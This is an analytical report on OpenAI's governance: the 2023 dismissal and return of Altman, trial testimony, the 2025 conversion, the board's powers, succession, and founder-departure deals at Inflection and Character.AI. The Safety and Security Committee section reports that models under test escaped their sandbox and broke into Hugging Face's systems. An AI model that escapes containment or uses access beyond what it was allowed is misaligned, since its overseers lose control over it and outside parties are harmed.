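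### Rival accounts of the motive

Toner has said that no single event caused the dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports video testimony in which she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had given examples in an interview two years earlier, covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had misinformed them about the company's safety procedures.

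According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified similarly about "buckets of concerns", among them lies and complaints from senior executives, and said the board could not trust what its chief executive told it. She had believed in OpenAI's nonprofit structure, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she was complaining that real authority had already passed to Altman, and the dismissal was an attempt to get it back.

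Press reports in the first days suggested other motives, such as alarm over a research breakthrough called Q\* or a split over how fast to sell products. The former directors testified mostly about trust. They discussed safety largely in connection with what Altman allegedly told colleagues about safety checks, although McCauley added that the stakes were about to get much higher.

Murati made the most specific allegation about safety. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She also accused him in her testimony of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

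Altman denies dishonesty. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings". Others have questioned his accusers' motives. Nadella wondered about "jealousies", and Altman had reduced Sutskever's role the month before the dismissal. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Toner may therefore have wanted to protect her own seat. But Sutskever voted with her only weeks later, which does not fit a simple division into two camps.

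The accounts against Altman are less independent than one would expect from their number. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had not checked several of the memo's claims with the people involved. He said it "didn't occur" to him because he fully believed Murati, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He had suggested in the memo that the directors might speak to particular colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had done so.

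Some of the evidence does not depend on Murati. Directors know first-hand what their chief executive failed to tell them. The New Yorker's reporters, who published a long investigation in April 2026, also saw memos by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the reporters called the collected material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* notes that one of them said the research included more than 100 interviews and over 200 pages of documents. Amodei runs a competitor, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but his complaints arose separately from Murati's.

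The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the only formal inquiry, which concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board that month. The conclusion does not show that the old directors were wrong, because a board may be entitled to dismiss someone it is not obliged to dismiss. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because nobody released a written report. Altman has said that the incoming directors received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputes this. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, testified that he saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

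The existence of the memo, the board's announcement, the text messages and the staff letter is documented, but most of the rest of the account comes from testimony. The jury in Musk's case did not have to decide which witnesses to believe about Altman's honesty, because it found that Musk had filed his claims too late.

| Allegation | Source | How well supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman wrongly said that lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | Murati, under oath | First-hand about the conversation; Sutskever does not know whether the model (GPT-4 Turbo) in fact went through the review |
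| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever, under oath | First-hand, but Sutskever was a party to the conflict |
| Altman lost an earlier job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour | Sutskever's memo, citing Murati, who cited Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer | Third-hand; Sutskever did not ask Lightcap |
| Altman and Brockman phoned staff to say there had been "an evil coup" | McCauley, under oath | Second-hand; she testified to reports that she and others heard |

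### Why the decision did not hold

The outside directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could outvote him three to one. They could have kept Shear in his post for as long as they liked, but he might soon have had almost no one left to lead. The directors therefore had little real authority left, even though their formal authority was intact.

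The board had given the staff and Microsoft little reason to accept the dismissal. Staff learned from an internal memo that there had been no "malfeasance", which ruled out the explanation most likely to satisfy them. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella wanted to know whether fraud, financial misconduct or a security problem had led to the decision, and never got a clear answer. Shear began by promising to investigate the dismissal himself.

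The directors evidently could explain themselves in private. In a text message quoted by AIChief, Murati told Altman that she had heard all the reasons why he could not be chief executive. It is less clear why the directors did not explain themselves to the staff. Much of the written evidence had come from Murati, so publishing it would have exposed the person the directors had just put in charge. It was also mostly unchecked, and Altman would have contested it line by line. Legal pressure may have played a part. Toner told an interviewer that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

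Choosing Murati was probably the most damaging mistake. She had supplied evidence and discussed Altman's removal with Sutskever, so the directors had some grounds for expecting her support, but they appear not to have confirmed it. Within two days she was working for Altman's return, and the board had no second candidate ready. Toner later testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. Murati says she knew throughout that she had to restore order. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, found that the documents Murati produced "mostly confuse her own story".

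Microsoft's position further weakened the board's. A developer keeps its computing contracts after a walkout, but that was of little help to OpenAI because its main supplier of computing power had also offered to employ its staff. Nadella testified that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have its stake in the technology. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Microsoft could accept Altman working at either OpenAI or Microsoft, while the directors had no comparable fallback.

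The dismissal also came when Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and it put the sale in doubt. Some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. More than a hundred OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic.

Most of these problems resulted from the directors' secrecy. Warning Microsoft, sounding out senior staff or interviewing the people named in the memo would have increased the risk that Altman found out, and he needed to win over only one of the four directors to block the dismissal. The directors seem to have focused on getting the votes and given little thought to what would happen afterwards. Sutskever had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way".

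### What 745 signatures show

Commentators often treat the staff letter as a vote of confidence in Altman. To see why it is weak evidence of that, take an invented engineer who is deciding on Monday whether to sign. Her shares will fetch \$2 million if Altman returns and the sale goes ahead, and \$200,000 if he does not and the company falls apart. Let $\theta$ be what his return is worth to her apart from the money, which is negative if she distrusts him. Her signature raises the chance of his return by a small amount $\delta$. Her gain from signing is then

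$$G = \delta\,(1{,}800{,}000 + \theta) + r - k$$

Here $r$ is the loss she expects to avoid by signing, since Altman might return and hold it against the few who refused. $k$ is the expected cost of having signed if the board wins, mainly the risk to her job. We assume that $\delta$ is one in a thousand and that $k$ is \$20,000 if she has no other employer to go to. A promise from Microsoft to match her pay reduces $k$ to roughly zero.

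| Engineer's view of Altman | No outside job | Matching job | Matching job and peer pressure ($r$ = \$5,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would pay \$1 million to have him back | −\$17,200 | +\$2,800 | +\$7,800 |
| Would pay \$1 million to be rid of him | −\$19,200 | +\$800 | +\$5,800 |
| Would pay \$3 million to be rid of him | −\$21,200 | −\$1,200 | +\$3,800 |

In the first column nobody signs, not even the admirer. With a matching job, an engineer who would give up \$1 million to be rid of Altman signs anyway, because she stands to lose more than that on her shares. With some peer pressure as well, everyone signs. A single signature hardly affects the outcome, so the engineer's opinion of Altman counts for little in the sum, and a modest fear of standing out can outweigh it. (The model ignores people who sign simply to express what they think, and there were surely many.)

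The same point holds for the total. Suppose half the staff trusted Altman, and 99% of them signed, along with 94.5% of the rest. Overall, 96.75% would have signed, or 745 out of 770. Learning that a particular employee had signed would then raise the chance that she trusted him from 50% to about 51%. A company in which nearly everyone trusted him would produce the same total.

At least two signatories had serious doubts about Altman. Sutskever had recommended his dismissal and told him of it on a video call three days earlier. He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati criticised Altman's leadership under oath and said she had backed his return because she feared instability, according to Free Press Journal. Money is harder to rule out as a motive than either of them suggests. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, but his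 lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. By 2026 he valued his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Some employees also sincerely supported Altman. Brockman, Pachocki and two other researchers resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered them anything. In the example, they correspond to people who act in the first column, where signing is not worthwhile. They were close to Altman, though, and had reason to expect him to start something new. Dozens more quit on Sunday night when they heard about Shear. The jump from dozens of resignations to hundreds of signatures on Monday looks like an effect of Microsoft's offer, but signing is also much easier than resigning, and the talks had collapsed by then.

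The evidence of peer pressure comes mainly from Altman's opponents. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Nobody has shown how widespread this fear was. But 745 employees signed the letter and only about 25 did not, so the last few to decide must have known that they would be conspicuous if they refused.

The board needed employees to stay, so their threat to leave for Microsoft was effective whether they made it out of loyalty or to protect their shares. Most probably hoped never to go to Microsoft, where matching pay would not have replaced their OpenAI equity. They therefore had good reason to make the threat and to want it to succeed quickly.

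### Could the board have succeeded?

The case that the directors were wrong about Altman is based on WilmerHale's conclusion and the memo's unchecked claims. Both give reason to doubt that the directors had proved enough to dismiss him, but they are weaker evidence that the complaints were false. Murati helped to bring Altman back, yet she repeated the central charge under oath more than two years later. Her testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But she had handed over much the same material in 2023, when she worked for Altman and had a good deal to lose.

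A more sympathetic view is that the board was right but unprepared. The testimony fits this view better, at least on the lack of preparation. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". It is harder to say whether they were right, because they did not investigate enough to find out. A few interviews with the people named in the memo could have produced first-hand evidence for the third-hand stories, or shown that some of them were false. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, attributes the reversal to the directors' failure to persuade executives and employees, and evidence they had checked would have given them something to persuade people with.

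It is also possible that no board could have removed Altman. He was the company's main fundraiser, its largest investor wanted to work with him wherever he went, and most of the staff stood to gain financially from his return. Yet much depended on Murati, who has said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. If she had that much influence, she could presumably have used it to defend the dismissal, and the directors would have faced a divided staff instead of a nearly unanimous one.

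The board could also have waited for the share sale to close, so that employees had their money before they had to choose. But new directors might have filled the empty seats in the meantime, and the majority of four might not have lasted. Better preparation would probably have improved the directors' chances, but not enough to make success likely. Microsoft could still have offered jobs to everyone, and many employees who believed the board's explanation might have preferred to keep the company together under a chief executive they did not fully trust.

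## Who controls OpenAI now?

Going by the appointments OpenAI has announced, the eleven directors of its nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, have the final say over who runs OpenAI in December 2026. They choose the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group, who can dismiss the chief executive. Nine of the eleven, including Altman, sit on both boards, so most of the Foundation's directors oversee a board they belong to.

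### How the board filled up again

Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo made up the board that took Altman back. In March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its inquiry, they returned Altman to the board and added three new members: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. In June, OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment of Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, followed in August, and OpenAI described him as a technical director whose research is mainly about AI safety. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined in January 2025.

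Simo later gave up her seat to join OpenAI's management, and Summers resigned in November 2025 after his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was published. Two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, became directors in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointments with a stock market listing that could come in 2027. In September, the eleventh director, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, joined only the Foundation's board.

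The sitting directors picked the newcomers themselves. Of the four people who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo is still a director.

The executives who had turned against Altman have also left. Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati that September, and both founded start-ups. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, announced their departures on the same day as Murati. Brockman took three months' leave and returned in November. There is no public proof that Altman pushed anyone out. But the directors of 2023 had learned much of what they knew from Murati and Sutskever, and today's directors would need other senior people willing to bring them complaints.

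### What the 2025 conversion changed

In 2023 the nonprofit's board ran all of OpenAI and could dismiss the chief executive directly. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending this arrangement. The nonprofit would have become a charity for health care, education and science, with a minority stake in a company it no longer controlled.

Attorneys general supervise charities, so the plan depended on Delaware and California not objecting. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and later hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. OpenAI announced in early May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI still accused the petitioners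 of "serious misconceptions". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. New share issues have since reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to about 23.3%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

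The Foundation controls the company through special shares, called Class N stock, that let it appoint and remove directors regardless of the size of its stake. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell the business, or create new shares that can vote in director elections. Investors who buy shares in a stock market listing therefore could not vote in those elections unless the Foundation agreed.

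Either the Foundation or two-thirds of the shareholders' votes can remove a director under the company's certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain explains. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot use this power against more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they cannot choose the replacements, so they have only a veto over particular people. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation as having the sole power both to appoint and to remove directors, but the attorneys general used the word "sole" only for appointments.

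The Foundation may also give up its Class N stock if its own board decides to. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to any charter amendment that weakens those shares. The attorney general can object in that time but has no automatic veto. To stop the change, the state would have to go to court, a right that both attorneys general reserved, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own.

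Most of the other conditions are meant to keep the Foundation's directors independent and informed. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked twenty commitments against the public record. It rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, often only because there was no evidence to the contrary. The group campaigned against the conversion, but the gaps it lists are mostly easy to verify.

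| Condition | Position in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, within a year | Christiano joined in September |
| A majority of independent directors on the company's board | Altman is the only manager on it, but Vélez and Vince run significant customers of OpenAI |
| Audit, pay and nominating committees made up of independent directors | No public confirmation that they exist |
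| Staff and resources for the Foundation | Staff for grant-making, none known for oversight, and no chief executive as of September |
| A public report each year on progress towards the mission | None as of September; the first was due around the end of October |

Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the first condition, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter (NFP is the nonprofit). If "current" means already serving in October 2025, a newcomer like Christiano would not count. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" off the company's board, which suggests that it first had an existing director in mind. That move would have reduced the overlap between the two boards, whereas adding Christiano left every shared director in place.

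Critics regard the overlap between the two boards as the main weakness. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit did try to do so once, for five days in November 2023. Transformer adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps deliver.

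Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove protects those directors from OpenAI's big shareholders. The group cites a Financial Times report from February 2025, when Musk was making an unsolicited bid for OpenAI. The report said that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit as a defence, and that founders often use similar rights to entrench themselves. The same shares can serve either purpose, depending on who holds the eleven seats.

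### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Foundation's strongest power over the company's daily work belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive helped to review his own company's safety decisions. Altman left the committee in a reorganisation that September. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. With Christiano, the committee has five members if nobody has left since then.

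The committee oversees safety and security in the development and release of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, secured by a contract between the Foundation and the company. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive.

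On safety and security issues, the company's directors also have a stricter duty than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation. When deciding these issues, they must consider only the mission and may give no weight to what shareholders stand to lose.

The case for applying this rule to a decision to dismiss the chief executive would depend on the directors' reasons. If they acted because he had misled them about safety checks, they could argue that the rule applied and that the law barred them from weighing the effect on a share sale. The argument would be weaker if they had generally stopped trusting him. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue, nor has it published the contract or the September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

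Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. He said it had formally asked for delays to two models, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He reported no resistance from the company. It is less clear how much the committee sees before a model is ready for release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A veto over release does little to prevent harm during testing. The committee's general authority also covers development, but there is no public account of whether anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

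Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee has its own staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop the company's products, and Taylor is the person best placed to know how the directors see the nonprofit.

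Christiano adds expertise to the committee. The OpenAI Foundation notes that he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He remains an adviser there but will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything concerning OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He may observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

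The committee cannot dismiss anyone. If a chief executive defied it, its members would have to persuade a majority of the Foundation's board to act, and most of those directors would be judging a dispute they had already taken part in as directors of the company.

### Musk's attempt to change control through the courts

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $44 million between 2016 and 2020. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of it, either through a majority stake in a new for-profit company or by merging it into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court, accusing them of breaking the founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. That August he brought a similar case, *Musk v. Altman*, in federal court.

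In May 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let others proceed, including fraud and unjust enrichment. Musk changed his demands in April 2026, shortly before the trial. He asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman from the board and reverse the conversion. If he had won all this, the court would have removed a director the Foundation wanted to keep and undone a structure two attorneys general had accepted.

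The jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued after the three-year limitation period ended. It therefore did not decide whether the founders had made him a binding promise, or whether the conversion betrayed the purpose of the donors' gifts. An appeals court could consider those questions only if it first overturned the finding on timing.

California's memorandum states that it does not affect the parties' rights in any other litigation, and that the state relied on what OpenAI had told it. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office declined to join Musk's case in 2025 but kept its own power to sue. Not For Private Gain argues that the state attorneys general could now intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. State intervention is probably the most credible outside threat to the board, because a state does not have to show that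 it was a wronged donor and its officials are entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders.

Outsiders did learn more about OpenAI from the lawsuit. Kolter's account of the delayed models and Taylor's description of the nonprofit both come from their trial testimony.

### Who would take over from Altman?

OpenAI does not appear to have named a successor to Altman or an emergency replacement. It has fewer candidates now than at the start of 2026. Simo, who stepped down in July because of illness, had run a listed company and sat on OpenAI's board. Brad Lightcap, for years the chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, also left in 2026. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

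Greg Brockman has taken on much of the work and is now both president and chief executive of Applications, the division that Simo used to run. Sarah Friar remains chief financial officer. OpenAI has also recruited from outside, most recently hiring Jill Hazelbaker from Uber as chief corporate affairs officer. *OpenAI taps former Uber executive Jill Hazelbaker to lead corporate affairs* (Hsiao, 2026) describes her job as shaping how the company deals with the public and with institutions.

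Simo's illness was not planned, and giving her duties to Brockman, a co-founder who knew the company, was the obvious way to fill the gap. The move is therefore weak evidence of a relay succession, though it resembles the start of one. OpenAI's public statements do not present Brockman as the heir. He has also not regained the board seat he lost in 2023, so the directors who would have to choose him do not work with him on the board.

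Brockman would be a reasonable stand-in if Altman fell ill, but a poor one if the board dismissed Altman, because he resigned within hours when it did so in 2023. The directors therefore need a separate plan for a contested dismissal, which should name someone who has agreed in advance to serve. They could ask Friar, a fellow director or someone outside the company. Taylor has run a large software company, as co-chief executive of Salesforce, but he has his own start-up to lead.

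OpenAI may have a private succession plan, since boards often keep the names of emergency successors secret. Having no plan would not be unusual, as few of the leadership changes that Cvijanović and colleagues studied followed a disclosed one. The nominating and governance committee that the attorneys general required would be the natural group to oversee a plan, but OpenAI has not said who sits on that committee.

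### Dismissing Altman under today's rules

Suppose the directors want to remove Altman in early 2027. The company's board would vote first. It has nine members: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez, Vince and Altman. If all nine attend, five votes are enough.

The company's board would find it harder to remove Altman in secret than in 2023, because it cannot act in writing without his signature. The other directors would have to hold a meeting, and as a director he would normally receive notice of it. He would then have at least a little time to call Microsoft, the staff and any wavering colleagues.

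The vote would end his job as chief executive but leave him a director of the company. The Foundation's board would have to vote to remove him from that seat, and vote again to remove him as one of the Foundation's own directors. The same people could hold all three votes in one afternoon, with Kolter and Christiano joining for the last two.

There are two formal ways to reverse the decision from above. The Foundation could replace the company's directors with people who would reinstate Altman. Alternatively, shareholders with two-thirds of the votes could remove up to three of the nine directors, and the remaining directors could vote again. The table shows both under the assumptions most favourable to Altman: that he votes on his own case, that Kolter and Christiano side with him, and that nobody fills the empty seats before the second vote.

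| Company board's vote (for and against dismissal) | Foundation's board | Company's board after shareholders remove three opponents of Altman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–4 | 5–6, reversed | 2–4, reversed |
| 6–3 | 6–5, stands | 3–3, stands |
| 7–2 | 7–4, stands | 4–2, stands |
| 8–1 | 8–3, stands | 5–1, stands |

A dismissal backed by six votes would stand under either route, but one backed by five might be overturned. In the closest case, a conflict-of-interest rule could decide the outcome, because if Altman had to stand aside, the Foundation's board would split five to five and could not overturn the dismissal. Kolter and Christiano could also join four of the shared directors to form a majority of the Foundation's board, which could then replace the company's directors and force a dismissal that the company's board had rejected.

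The shareholders' route is slower and needs Microsoft's support. Removal requires two-thirds of the votes. If votes follow ownership and the Foundation opposes the removal, the other shareholders have 77.5% of the votes, and about 86% of those would have to be in favour. Without Microsoft's 23.3%, they would have only 54.2%. The Foundation's stake is too small to block a removal alone, and each new issue of shares to investors makes it smaller.

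In 2023 the directors lost without anyone formally overruling them, so informal pressures matter more than these sums. The pressure Microsoft can apply has weakened in one way and grown in another. In 2023 it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but since April 2026 it has been free to buy computing power elsewhere when Microsoft cannot supply enough, so a threat from Microsoft would no longer put all of its computing at risk. But if OpenAI fell apart, Microsoft would have a better claim to what was left than it had in 2023. Its old stake carried no vote, and its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level across the board) until the 2025 deal removed that exclusion.

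A mass walkout would be harder to organise now than in 2023. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, compared with 770 when the staff signed their letter, and its valuation is $852 billion, about ten times the one at which Thrive was about to buy shares. Another employer would have to commit far more money to match everyone's pay. Many of the staff also joined after 2023 and owe Altman no particular loyalty. But losing even a few dozen researchers who understood the next model could do much of the same damage, and several rivals would hire them within days.

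Employees would again have a financial reason to support whatever ended the crisis fastest. OpenAI has filed for a stock market listing, which Altman has said will come in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, most employees have few chances to sell their shares, so another dismissal before the listing would threaten their wealth, much as the 2023 dismissal threatened the Thrive sale. After the listing, they could sell once any restrictions on their shares had expired, and those who had sold would have less reason to sign a protest letter.

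Investors have gained the most power since 2023, when they could only complain, threaten to sue or withhold money. They can now vote on removing directors, and the company depends on them for much larger sums. A listing would spread their shares among thousands of holders, which would make it harder to assemble the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors. But it would also make investors' reaction to a leadership decision public, because the share price would reflect it on the first day of trading afterward.

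## What happens when founders leave an AI start-up?

OpenAI's employees got their way in 2023 by threatening to leave. The founders of several smaller developers did leave, often for larger companies with more money and computing power. Their start-ups mostly survived, but whether they kept trying to build leading models depended more on whether their research leaders stayed than on who had been chief executive.

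The founders in Wasserman's study lost their posts after outside investors gained power. At AI start-ups, investors have more often had to accept a founder's decision to leave.

### Inflection and the licence-and-hire deal

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman, who was then on OpenAI's board. The company made a chatbot called Pi, raised more than $1.5 billion and reached a valuation of $4 billion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, and Inflection named Sean White as its new chief executive. Most of Inflection's 70 employees followed Suleyman and Simonyan to Microsoft, which agreed to pay the start-up $650 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024).

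Microsoft did not buy Inflection. It used a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. Such a deal usually has these parts:

1. The large company offers the founders jobs. They are free to accept, so neither the start-up's board nor its shareholders get a vote on whether they go.
2. It makes offers to the other employees it wants, who often prefer to keep working with the founders.
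3. The start-up licenses its models and code to the large company. The licence is non-exclusive, which means that the start-up can still use the technology and license it to others. Under Delaware law shareholders must approve a merger or a sale of substantially all the company's assets, but the board can normally grant a non-exclusive licence by itself.
4. The start-up promises not to sue over the hiring.
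5. The large company pays the start-up, whose board can pass the money on to shareholders as a dividend or by buying back their shares.
6. The board appoints someone to run what is left.

A large part of the company's value changes hands this way, even if its shares do not. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* repeats press reports that Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue. The split is not a reliable measure of what Microsoft valued, because Microsoft was negotiating for the whole package and had legal reasons to call most of the price a licence fee.

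Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) cited a person familiar with the deal who said that Inflection's investors would be "made whole". Some of them, including the venture capital firms Greylock and Dragoneer, reportedly got one and a half times their money. But the $650 million Microsoft paid could not by itself have repaid the $1.5 billion Inflection had raised. Unspent cash may have covered part of the gap, and Microsoft, which was also an investor, had less need to be repaid because it was getting the staff.

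Hoffman had interests on every side of the deal, as a co-founder of Inflection, a partner at Greylock and a member of Microsoft's board. That does not make the terms unfair, but Inflection shareholders who disliked them had no merger vote in which to oppose them.

The structure also affects how competition law applies. American companies must notify regulators before a large purchase of shares or assets, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not count as such a purchase. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, however, decided in September 2024 that hiring the team and licensing the technology together amounted to a merger it could review, and then cleared it.

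### Character.AI and the price of letting founders go

Google made a similar deal five months later. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate historical and fictional characters. On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced that both were returning to Google, which would get a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's language models. Reuters reported that Dominic Perella, Character.AI's general counsel, immediately became interim chief executive.

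About 30 employees followed Character.AI's founders to Google, according to The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Most of the staff stayed to work on the product, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI in a strategic*. The deal bought out existing investors at a valuation of $2.5 billion, up from $1 billion at the previous funding round but below the $5 billion discussed in talks the year before, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Founders Rejoin Google in Major Licensing Deal Amid AI Antitrust Concerns*. An investor who bought in at the $1 billion valuation would have received roughly two and a half times their money in under two years.

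It is not obvious why the investors got so much. Suppose that the founders will leave whatever their board decides. The large company should then pay the start-up at most what the licence saves it, $L$, plus the expected cost of a lawsuit over the hiring, $S$. The start-up should accept anything above what granting the licence costs it, $c$, plus what it could expect to win in court, $W$. The price $P$ therefore satisfies

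$$c + W \le P \le L + S$$

When founders leave, the investors can get no more than the licence and the avoided lawsuit are worth to the buyer, however much the start-up was worth with its founders. If it was worth \$4 billion with them, and the licence and the avoided lawsuit are together worth \$400 million to the buyer, the investors can get at most \$400 million. The founders can take their own part of the value with them without paying for it.

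If the founders instead refuse to leave until their investors are compensated, the buyer might pay up to $L + S + T$, where $T$ is what the team is worth to it. Founders have selfish reasons to insist on this, since they own shares too and may want to raise money again. The payouts at Inflection and Character.AI look more like this case. If so, the investors owed their returns largely to the founders' goodwill and only partly to rights they could have enforced.

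Employees who stay behind face more financial risk. In July 2025, Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, in a $2.4 billion deal from which many of the remaining staff stood to get little. Over the following weekend, another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company and promised every employee a share of the proceeds.

Both Inflection and Character.AI gave up building frontier models. Inflection turned to business customers, and White said in late 2024 that it would no longer compete to build the next generation of models. Character.AI had already concluded that it could adapt other developers' trained models because so many were available. It appointed a permanent chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in June 2025, ten months after the founders left. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, after several families sued over harm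 to their children. Suleyman took a leading role in AI development at Microsoft, and Shazeer did the same at Google.

### A founder with most of the votes

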